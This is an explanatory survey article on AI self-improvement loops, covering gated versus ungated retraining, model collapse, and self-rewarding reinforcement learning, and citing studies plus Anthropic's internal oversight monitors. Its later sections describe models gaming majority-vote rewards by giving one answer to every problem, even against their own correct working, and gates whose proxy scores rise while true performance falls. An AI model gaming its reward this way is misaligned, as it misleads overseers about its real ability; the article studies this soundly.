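# Self-improvement with and without a gate: drift, error accumulation and how to test for decline

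## The self-improvement loop and the gate

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means that a system helps produce a better version of itself. A language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) may learn from its own solutions to practice problems. An agent, which is a model running in a loop with tools and a memory, may keep notes on its failures, reword its own instructions or edit the program that runs it. The mathematician I. J. Good and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote about self-improving machines long before anyone could build one, but most of the research is very new. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% of them appeared in 2026.

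In Chen and colleagues' definition of self-improvement, "better" means better according to some evaluator, which can be a proof checker, a set of tests, another model or a person. They trace every failure they describe in self-evaluating systems to this dependence on an evaluator. The question here is what happens over many repetitions when no evaluator checks a system's output before it shapes the next version, and how much changes when one does.

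### Four steps

A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which a system produces data or changes and the next version grows out of them. One pass through the loop is a round; papers also say generation or iteration. Each round has four steps:

1. The system produces something, such as answers, notes, a new prompt or an edit to its code.
2. A gate may judge it. A gate is a rule that accepts or rejects what enters the next version. An ungated loop has no such step, and everything goes through.
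3. Whatever went through changes the system.
4. The next round starts from the changed system.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes the loop in three parts: a solver that carries out tasks, a proposer that suggests a modified solver, and a gate that returns 1 or 0. If the gate returns 1, the candidate becomes the incumbent, meaning the version in use. If it returns 0, the old incumbent stays. The proposer then works from the result, so a wrong decision loses points in that round and also changes which candidates come up later.

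Step 4 makes this a loop. A chatbot that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake improves only that answer, and the fix is lost when the conversation ends. Changes can accumulate only if they are what *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) calls "inherited", meaning that the improvement procedure keeps them, based on the evidence collected so far, and later generations start from them.

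A self-improvement loop can change several parts of a system. The most basic is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts these numbers so that the output comes closer to given examples or earns a higher score. In STaR, an early system of this kind, a model writes out solutions to problems with known answers, and the solutions that reach the right answer go into the training set for the next round.

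The other places lie outside the weights, in what engineers call the harness: everything around the model that turns it into an agent. Reflexion changes memory. After an attempt at a task, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Promptbreeder changes prompts, by producing variants of the instructions for a task and breeding further variants from those that score well. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes code. It edits its own agent program and tests the result, and, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes, it keeps an archive of diverse agents, so that a new edit can start from an older branch as well as from the latest one. (The name nods to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps.)

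A system can also change how it improves. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes changes to one answer, to a component that the agent reuses across tasks, and to the mechanism that generates later changes. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* defines a generation as the model, the harness, the improvement procedure and the store of experience. The parts a round may rewrite include the improvement procedure, which has a verification stage. The general scheme therefore allows the system to change the gate unless someone decides to keep it fixed, and experimenters need to report whether it was fixed.

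### Kinds of gate

A sample gate accepts or rejects individual pieces of training data or memory, such as one solution proposed for the training set. An update gate accepts or rejects a whole candidate version of the system, usually after running it and the current version on the same set of tasks.

The distinction matters because a training set can be bad even when every sample in it is good. Suppose a model attempts a thousand problems and a sample gate keeps every correct solution. Most of the correct solutions will be to easy problems, so the training set will be skewed towards easy problems, and checking solutions one at a time won't reveal the skew. An update gate can detect its effect if the gate's test includes enough hard problems. However, an update gate accepts or rejects all of a candidate's changes together, even if nine are good and one is bad, and each decision requires a full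 run of testing.

Gates also differ in where the rule comes from. An external gate has a rule that does not depend on the system in training, such as a compiler or a fixed set of tests (papers also say exogenous). A self-gate uses the system's own judgement, and so it changes as the system changes. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, one of the training loops in the survey by Chen and colleagues, the model grades its own answers and then trains towards those it graded highly. Either origin can go with either scope:

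| | External gate | Self-gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sample gate | Keep a solution if its final answer matches the known one | Keep an answer if the model that wrote it rates it highly |
| Update gate | Adopt a new version if it passes a fixed set of tests | Adopt a new version if the current version prefers its outputs |

An external check can still be a poor one. A fixed test, for example, may have mistakes in its answer key. Another external check is what Gao and colleagues call a greedy gate, which accepts a candidate whenever it outscores the current version on a fixed validation set (a set of tasks reserved for such decisions). This is common practice, but when they ran it with two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, an average of 45.59% of the updates it accepted were inferior to the version they replaced. They explain that a worse candidate can score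 higher by luck, because the number of tasks is limited, or because candidates come to fit those particular tasks when every round reuses them.

An external gate also brings outside information into the loop. This information is called grounding, and it includes real data, test results and human corrections. A loop can have grounding without a gate, for example when each round's training data combines fresh human writing with everything the model produces. If an experiment provides test results only in its gated condition, the gated and ungated conditions differ in both gating and grounding.

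People act as gates too. Chen and colleagues sort systems by who validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, an automatic signal with people auditing the outcomes, or the system alone. In nearly all the work they surveyed, people audit the outcomes. Loops that run with no human check and can also rewrite their own evaluators are rare in the literature, so direct evidence about them is limited.

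### Models that help to build models

AI developers already use models to build models on a large scale. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about eleven weeks with the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to a passage of the assessment quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan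 and Huamani, 2026), AI was not yet making "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise places agents that build and train models themselves in the future. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the research AI performs and how well people and software oversee it. By those measurements, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and carried out none of it fully autonomously (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Monitoring software blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent actions that month, and a later check flags some 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of them to people. Those monitors look for dangerous actions, but Anthropic also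 uses an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed code changes for defects before they merge. Because this loop has many gates, some of them human, its speed is not evidence of how an ungated loop would perform.

### Drift, decline and stability

The true score is performance on what people care about. Gao and colleagues define it as the expected score over the whole range of tasks the system might meet. Nobody can run all of those tasks, so people usually estimate the true score with a held-out test. This is a set of tasks kept out of training so that a good result cannot come from memorised answers. A gate or a reward replaces the true score with a measurement called the proxy score, which ideally rises and falls with the true score.

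Drift is change that happens over rounds without anyone selecting for it, and it may or may not do harm. Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of equation by three correct methods and uses each a third of the time. Those shares form a probability distribution, which is a list of the possible outcomes with the chance of each. The model then trains on its own solutions for a number of rounds. By chance it uses one method more often, the next version learns to favor that method, and the shares eventually reach 90%, 5% and 5%. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its outcomes, has dropped from 1.58 bits to 0.57. The system has drifted quite far, but its true score has not changed because every answer is still correct.

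The true score may fall later if equations turn up that only one of the neglected methods can handle, and the same drift then becomes a loss of ability. Advanced drift, where rare cases and variety disappear from a model trained repeatedly on model outputs, is called model collapse. Whether drift counts as harm therefore depends on what the true score includes. The narrowed model is as good as the old one for someone who wants correct answers to ordinary equations, but it is already worse for a teacher who wants to show a class different methods.

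A similar but milder effect appears even when a model only revises a text. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology much more than faithfulness to the meaning. Revision moved the text towards the reviser's own style more than it corrected the draft's errors. The study covered revisions of single texts, with nothing inherited, but it suggests that a loop of such revisions might drift in the same direction.

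Decline is a fall in the true score over rounds. A system is stable when its true score stays within a stated margin over a stated number of rounds, and the definition needs both numbers. With a margin of two percentage points, a system that loses half a point per round is stable over four rounds but not over twenty, by which time it has lost ten points. A four-round experiment and a twenty-round experiment could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, even if both sets of measurements were correct.

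Training and text generation both involve random choices, which a computer derives from a number called a random seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different scores, so a small fall in a single run may be a real decline or may be due to chance.

### The hypothesis and the claims inside it

In its simple form, the hypothesis is that ungated systems decline and gated ones stay stable. This combines at least four claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

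1. Errors enter. Some of what the system produces would make the next version worse. This is the least controversial of the four. Chen and colleagues cite an influential negative result by Huang and others: without external feedback, language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning, and trying to can make the answers worse. That result concerns single answers, though, and a bad answer is only the raw material of a bad update.

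2. Errors compound. A mistake that enters in round three has to survive into later rounds, or breed further mistakes there. It might not. Later training can dilute it, and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. The two cases lead to very different places. A system that starts at 80 points and loses 1% of its remaining score each round is at about 72 after ten rounds and about 48 after fifty. If each round's damage washes out in the next, the same system sits just under 80 indefinitely.

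3. The gate catches them. When a gate lets through a change that does harm, that is a false acceptance. The greedy gate shows how common these can be under a rule that most engineers would find reasonable. A gate can also only catch harm that registers in its own measurement, so a test of arithmetic will pass a version that has become worse at history.

4. The gate goes on catching them. A self-gate changes along with the system, for better or worse. An external gate stays put, but the proposals change, and they may come to suit the gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a mathematical study of gated loops, proves that accepted updates can raise the gate's score in every round while the true score falls. This is a proof of possibility, and how often it happens in real systems is a matter for experiment.

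The claims can fail separately. If errors enter but do not compound, ungated systems perform well enough and the gate is mostly overhead. If the gate works at first and then stops working, the gated system will still appear to be working as long as the experimenters judge it by the gate's own score.

A gate can also make the second half of the hypothesis trivially true by rejecting every proposal. The version in force then never changes, so the system is stable but learns nothing. Real gates can come close to this. Gao and colleagues warn that overly conservative statistical gates may reject beneficial updates and hold improvement back. An ungated system that gains twenty points and then loses five is in decline by the definition above, but it still ends fifteen points ahead of a gated system that never changed.

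## How sampling error builds up when a model is retrained on its own outputs

Errors can compound even when no output is wrong, as with the model that drifted towards one method of solving equations. A finite batch of outputs never exactly matches the distribution it was sampled from. A successor trained only on that batch learns these chance differences too, and its own outputs add new ones.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

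The simplest model that behaves this way is a bell curve, or Gaussian. It has only two numbers to learn, the mean (its centre) and the variance (a measure of its spread, equal to the square of the standard deviation). The first curve has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In each round, we draw n numbers from the current curve and use their mean and variance to define the next one.

When n is 100, the mean of the draws typically misses the centre of the curve by about 0.1, the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. The next curve is centred on that mean, so the next miss starts from there. Nothing pulls the centre back to 0, so it wanders. On average the squares of the misses add up, so after 25 rounds the root-mean-square distance from the start is 0.5, half the original standard deviation.

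The variance shrinks towards zero in almost every run, even though its expected value stays at 1. The expected value doesn't change because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1. With n = 100, this factor is typically about 14% above or below 1. A 14% rise followed by a 14% fall multiplies the variance by 1.14 × 0.86, or about 0.98, so the typical variance falls by about 1% per round and the median halves in about 69 rounds. The average stays at 1 only because the variance grows in a few runs. After 69 rounds, roughly one run in six has a variance above 1.6, and another one in six has a variance below 0.15.

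With n samples per round, the typical loss per round is about 1/n, so halving would take about 690,000 rounds at a million samples per round. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the standard deviation goes to zero with probability 1. It also proves that the chance of the standard deviation still exceeding a level ε after k rounds is at most (σ₀/ε) × e^(−k/(4n−1)), where σ₀ is the starting standard deviation. As the curve narrows, its centre moves in smaller and smaller steps until it settles, so a run ends as a spike in an arbitrary place.

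### Words that vanish

The loss is easier to see in language, which has many separate items rather than a single spread. Suppose a word makes up a fraction p of a model's output, and the successor estimates word frequencies by counting in a sample of n words from that output. The chance that the word is missing from the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 37% for a word expected to appear once in the sample, and about 1 in 22,000 for a word expected to appear ten times.

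A word's share can drift up and down for many rounds, but if the word is missing from one round's sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero and no later sample can contain it. Even a word that starts with ten appearances can disappear, because its count may fall to seven in the next round and four in the one after. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, it has about an 82% chance of surviving ten rounds and an 18% chance of surviving a hundred. A word that starts with a single appearance has chances of about 16% and 2%.

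If the loop runs long enough, one word eventually makes up all of the text. The chance that a given word does so equals its original share, so a word that starts with 20% of the text ends up with all of it in a fifth of the runs and disappears from the rest. Its average share across runs is still 20%, so averaging word frequencies across runs would not reveal that each run had lost all but one of its words.

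Unlike a model based only on word counts, a neural language model can still produce a word that is missing from its training sample, because it gives every word in its vocabulary some positive probability, but it also introduces other errors.

### The early experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, described three sources of such error: too few samples, a model whose form cannot fit the data, and imperfect training. The bell curve and lost word examples involve only the first. Together the three produce model collapse, which the paper divides into an early stage, when the model loses rare cases, and a late stage, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

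The main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, fine-tuned on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The collection was cut into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model continued each block for another 64 tokens, and the next generation was trained on these continuations. The experiment was run five times with different random seeds. Performance was measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the original test text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations when no original training text was kept. When a random 10% of the original data was included in every round, performance declined only slightly.

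The models' text also became strange. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Still, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later generations had kept much of what fine-tuning could teach them.

Sampling error was not the only cause of this decline. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, and this removes rare wording even without sampling error. They took their prompts from the original text in every round, which is a form of grounding and probably slowed the decline. The condition with 10% original data also trained for ten passes through the data, while the other trained for five, so differences between their results can't be attributed to the original data alone.

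Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues did similar work with image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024, first posted in July 2023), training every generation from scratch. One generator made faces, and another made handwritten digits. The team compared training on synthetic images only, on synthetic images plus a fixed set of real ones, and on synthetic images plus fresh real ones each round. They scored how realistic the images were and how much of the variety in real images they covered. With synthetic images only, both scores fell over five generations, and by the tenth the digits were illegible. Adding the fixed real set slowed the fall. With enough fresh real images in each round, quality and variety held steady.

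They also varied how the generators produced images. People often push such systems towards typical, good-looking output, which kept the images realistic but made variety disappear faster. The bell curve shows why. If each round draws from a curve with 90% of the fitted variance, the median variance at n = 100 halves in 6 rounds instead of 69. A larger sample barely helps, because most of the shrinkage now comes from the 10% cut rather than from chance. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations with 100, 300 and 500 samples a round. Larger samples clearly delayed the loss of variance when there was no selection, but with biased selection the variance fell fast at every sample size. A sample gate that prefers typical outputs can therefore be worse than no gate.

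### Is collapse too slow to matter?

If halving the variance takes 0.69n rounds and n is in the millions, sampling error alone looks harmless. Suresh and colleagues concluded roughly this for models that fit their data nearly as well as possible. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that variance usually falls too slowly to be a practical concern, but they found a much faster failure. They trained a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, on photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection, then trained each successor only on images generated by its predecessor.

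With 32,768 images to start from, the early models produced pictures unlike any in their training sets, but within several rounds the models could only copy training images. The average distance from a generated image to the nearest training image fell almost exponentially, and it fell faster with smaller sets. With 1,024 images, the model copied from the start. The generated images still covered roughly the same overall range, but they formed tight clusters within it, which variance measures poorly. The timetable for a bell curve's decline therefore does not carry over to a neural network, which can also fail in other ways.

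*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) traces the growth of error to the new randomness in each round and shows that larger samples in later rounds can slow or prevent that growth, even without outside data. In the bell-curve case, the total typical loss of variance is about the sum of 1/n over all the rounds, where n is the sample size in each round. If the sample grows as 100, 200, 300 and so on, the sum grows without limit, but so slowly that only about 7% of the variance is lost after a thousand rounds. If the sample grows as 100, 400, 900 and so on, the sum never exceeds about 1.6%, however many rounds are run. Generating ever-larger samples gets expensive, and it works only against sampling error.

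### Keeping the old data

All of these collapses involve discarding data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two loops, one that replaces the data each round and one that accumulates it, so that every generation trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far. The accumulating loop has grounding because it keeps the original data, but it has no gate because it doesn't filter anything.

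In one experiment, researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic, but what matters is that it came from outside the retraining loop. The researchers trained a new model from scratch in each round. Error on test stories rose at every model size when each round's generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

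Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain the difference by itself. To check, the team let the fully synthetic set grow to the same size. Models still got worse, but more slowly. Results for other kinds of data were slightly more mixed. The performance of a generator of molecular structures stayed roughly steady over eight rounds of accumulation. A face generator's error kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces.

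The mathematics is clearest for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round adds new noise to the labels. Under replacement, all of that noise carries over into later models, so after n rounds the error is n times that of the first model. Under accumulation, the data from round i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the pool, so it adds only 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. If each round instead uses only new synthetic data but more of it, the terms are 1/i and their sum grows logarithmically. The table gives the error relative to the first model.

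| Rounds | Replace | Replace, with a set that grows each round | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.5 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Whether accumulation "avoids collapse" depends on what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays below some limit. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) sets a stricter standard, distinguishing a loop that levels off below the quality of its first model from one that never loses quality. In the regression example, accumulation lets the error grow by 64% before it levels off. Whether that loss of quality is acceptable depends on the margin.

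Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that adding a fixed set of real images only delays an inevitable decline. However, their loop drew its synthetic images mostly from the latest model and discarded earlier ones, so the newest errors always had a large weight. A decline over several generations also looks the same whether it will continue or level off. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed real set did not prevent the decline, but not that the decline would continue indefinitely.

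*When AI Eats Itself* (2024) also describes real data as "only temporary relief", but for the practical reason that good real data is scarce and the right balance is hard to maintain. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions, which are assumptions about how well-behaved the models and their fitting procedure are.

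### A steady supply from outside

A loop can also take in new outside data every round. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proved that the distribution ends as a single point with probability 1 if there are no outside samples, but keeps fluctuating if they make up any constant share above zero, however small. In the second case, the distribution's average in the long run equals the outside source, and a lost word can come back.

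The cost is noise. If 5% of a large sample comes from the real source each round and the rest from the current model, the typical error in a word's frequency settles at about 3.2 times what a fully real sample of the same size would give. (Training on the 5% alone would make it about 4.5 times, so the synthetic data does some good here by carrying forward what earlier rounds took in.)

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, ask how much outside correction a loop needs over its whole life. (Solomonoff induction, in their title, is an idealised method of prediction that favours short explanations.) They leave chance aside at first and treat the update as a weighted average. Let P be the outside distribution, Q_t the model's distribution after t rounds, and α_t the share of outside correction in round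 t. Then

Q_t = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_{t−1}.

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q_t − P = (1 − α_t)(Q_{t−1} − P).

Each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − α_t. After t rounds, the fraction of the starting error still left is the product

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_t).

With a constant share of 5%, this is 0.95^50 after 50 rounds, or about 8%. If the share instead falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product after t rounds is 1/(t + 1). After 50 rounds that is about 2%, less than the constant 5% leaves, even though the share has fallen to about 2% by the fiftieth round.

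But the outside share can fall too fast. If it is 1/(s + 1)² in round s, the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The error is then multiplied by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and the product of these factors approaches one half. Half of the starting error therefore remains, even though every round corrects some of it. The two schedules have different results because the sum of the shares in the first, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit, while the sum in the second, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, approaches about 0.64. Zenil and colleagues present this as a correction to the stronger claim that the outside share must stay above some fixed minimum.

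When a model is retrained on N samples of its own output instead of its full distribution, the chance that two random outcomes differ falls on average by a fraction 1/N each round. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still goes to zero if the share of outside data, summed over rounds, grows without limit and N times the share in each round also grows without limit, because the correction then outpaces the sampling noise.

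Their average leaves out errors that the training method makes every time, which more samples won't remove. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a loop with a fixed share of fresh data and shows that truncation, one of four error sources it identifies, is enough by itself to move the model progressively away from the real data. The weighted average can be extended to include such an error. If training adds the same error b in every round, the total settles at b divided by the share of outside data, so outside data limits the error but doesn't remove it. With a 5% share, a half-point error per round builds up to ten points.

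### From retraining to self-improvement

Zenil and colleagues draw the much wider conclusion, stated in their paper's subtitle, that self-improvement and the singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) are not near without "symbolic model synthesis". By this they mean building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models.

If a successor is trained only to reproduce its predecessor's outputs, the best possible successor is an exact copy. Chance can make the successor differ from that copy, but is no more likely to make it better than worse. A model therefore can't be reliably improved by pure imitation of itself, whether or not it collapses.

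Few people propose retraining a model on its unfiltered outputs as a way to improve it, though. A self-improvement loop normally includes something that favours some outputs over others, and then the copying argument no longer applies, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge. A chess program can generate all of its own games and still improve, because the rules determine who won. A theorem prover with a sound proof checker can also improve on its own outputs, and may train on almost no human text. The literature is broadly consistent with this limit on the copying argument. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, stronger checks go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided judgement of itself at the bottom.

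The weighted average cannot support the rest of the conclusion, because it tracks only the distance from a fixed distribution P. If P is human chess games, more correction towards P makes the program play more like the humans in the collection, and a program that plays better than all of them has moved away from P. The product of (1 − α_s) measures how well a loop preserves or recovers something that already exists, not how far a loop with a good test of success could go beyond it.

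A fixed stock of information does not rule out progress either. Zenil and colleagues point out that processing data cannot create new information about an unknown mechanism, but more computation can uncover what the data already implies, as when someone factors a large number. They define symbolic model synthesis by what a system does, so a neural network that proposes and tests explicit models counts, and they add that leading developers already build systems with such components. The claim that self-improvement is "not near" therefore depends on how good those systems are, which a formula for mixing data cannot determine.

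Nobody knows how much of the training data must come from outside the model just to keep it from getting worse. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarises work by Bertrand and others in which repeated fine-tuning need not cause collapse if the synthetic share is low enough. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) give safe limits for language models that depend on the task. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict the other results, because a model can stop gaining from extra data without getting worse from round to round.

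The share is also hard to measure. In the formula, α is a share of influence on the update, which need not equal the share of documents. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) treats the weight on real data as a separate choice from its quantity. One failed test may correct the model far more than a thousand real documents that repeat what it already represents well. Many of the experiments above also train a fresh model each round, so errors pass only through the data. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes this setting from true recursion, where each generation also inherits the previous one's weights and errors can pass through those too. A share that proved safe for a fresh model each round might be too small for a system that keeps updating itself.

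## How a system that rewards its own answers reinforces its mistakes

A self-improvement loop needs some way to favour good outputs over bad ones. Developers can check outputs against the correct answers when they have them, and otherwise they often use the model's own evaluation of its answers.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a reward scores each attempt, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. With a majority-vote reward, an attempt scores 1 if its final answer is the most common one among the attempts, and 0 otherwise. With a confidence reward, an attempt scores higher when the model's confidence in the words it generated is higher. Both rewards rely on the fact that a model's answers are more often right when its attempts agree or its confidence is high. The reward acts as a self-gate, and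 each update is a round of the loop because the updated model produces the next attempts.

### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means without an answer key.) Let p be the probability that an attempt ends in the most common answer. If training ran to completion against one round's vote, it would multiply the probability of each such attempt by a constant k greater than 1, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1:

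new p = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

Real training goes only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. With k = 2, a 60% majority would grow to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, whether or not the answer is right. He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 as long as the most common answer stays the same and every round raises its probability. They call this sharpening. It can remove variety much faster than sampling error, which has no preferred direction.

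A model answering 100 yes-or-no questions might be right 70% of the time on 60 of them and 30% of the time on the other 40, for an accuracy of 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%. Sharpening takes the first group to 100% and the second to 0%, so accuracy rises to 60% and stays there. The model has gained six points without learning anything new, because a majority vote over many of its original answers to each question would already have scored 60%. Before training, ten attempts at one of the 40 harder questions would include a right answer 97% of the time, but afterwards they never do.

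More votes don't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrong labels caused by chance in the vote from those caused by the model preferring the wrong answer. When a model prefers one of two answers with probability p, the chance that m votes pick the other one is at most e^(−2m(p − 1/2)²). For a 70% preference, this bound is about 8% with 31 votes and 0.03% with 101. Extra votes therefore make a wrong label more likely on the 40 harder questions. The votes also don't show which questions those are, because a 70–30 split looks the same whichever answer is right.

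He et al. checked the mechanism by training a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave.

### One answer to every question

If the 100 questions included 60 hard ones instead of 40, sharpening would lower accuracy from 46% to 40%, but the decline would still stop there. In real runs, accuracy can fall much further, because the model uses the same weights for every question and an update for one changes its answers to others. Unanimous attempts earn the full reward whatever they agree on, and giving the same answer to every question guarantees unanimity. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that a model could exploit a majority vote by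 answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw almost exactly this happen in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on 16 problems per round, treating the majority answer from 32 attempts at each problem as correct. For comparison, they trained the same model on true answers. They tested both versions on three sets of competition problems not used in training. The vote-trained model kept pace with the other early on, and at its best it roughly doubled its original accuracy.

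On DAPO, a set of 17,398 hard problems, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 rounds and then fell, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, agreement among the attempts, the proxy score, jumped, and the model's outputs diverged sharply from the original model's. After 1,200 rounds, the model answered 1 to every problem, along with some incoherent text. The decline began before the model had been through all the problems once, so repetition did not cause it. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. Both models held up better on MATH, an easier set, although the 7B model collapsed there too after more than two passes.

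He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Vote training at first matched or beat training on true answers, but then test accuracy fell while agreement kept climbing. To check whether poor settings were the cause, they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of attempts and the penalty for moving away from the original model, across five self-generated rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 rounds, or four passes through the data.

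Some confidence rewards failed in other ways. One rewarded a high probability for the whole response, which favours short responses because each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per word, and the model learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

A model's score can collapse even when it can still solve the problems. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 rounds. At round 846, one problem asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel turning against friction. The model's working reached the right result both times (68.4 grams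 for the sucrose), but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. All the attempts ended in 0, so they all matched the majority and earned the full reward. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training did not penalize the model for contradicting its own working.

### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Models trained on answers chosen by vote often improve nearly as much as models trained on true answers, even when many of the votes are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain that each training round adds the updates from many questions into one change to the shared weights. At practical batch sizes, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore matters mostly through its contribution to the combined update.

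Wilson and colleagues found that true labels push the model in a shared direction, while the errors from wrong votes mostly point in unrelated directions because the votes are wrong in different ways. As the batch grows, the useful part of the update therefore outgrows the errors. A hundred pushes of length 1 add up to 100 if they all point the same way, but only to about 10, the square root of 100, if their directions are unrelated.

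They compared the two kinds of update on five models, from Qwen and from Meta's Llama family, using the cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposed ones. After correction for the random choice of questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on every model. They then corrupted the true labels deliberately on one of the models:

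| Labels flipped | Cosine, flipped at random | Cosine, flipped by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from estimation error. The shared rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The same number of errors could therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on whether they followed a common pattern.

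These results also show that the accuracy of the original vote is not a strict ceiling, because what the model learns on some questions can carry over to others. The example of the 100 questions leaves this out because it treats each question separately. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes for 20 rounds and tested it on problems outside the training set. Of 66 difficult problems on which the majority was wrong at the start, 13 had a right majority at the end, about three times as many as chance changes in the vote would explain.

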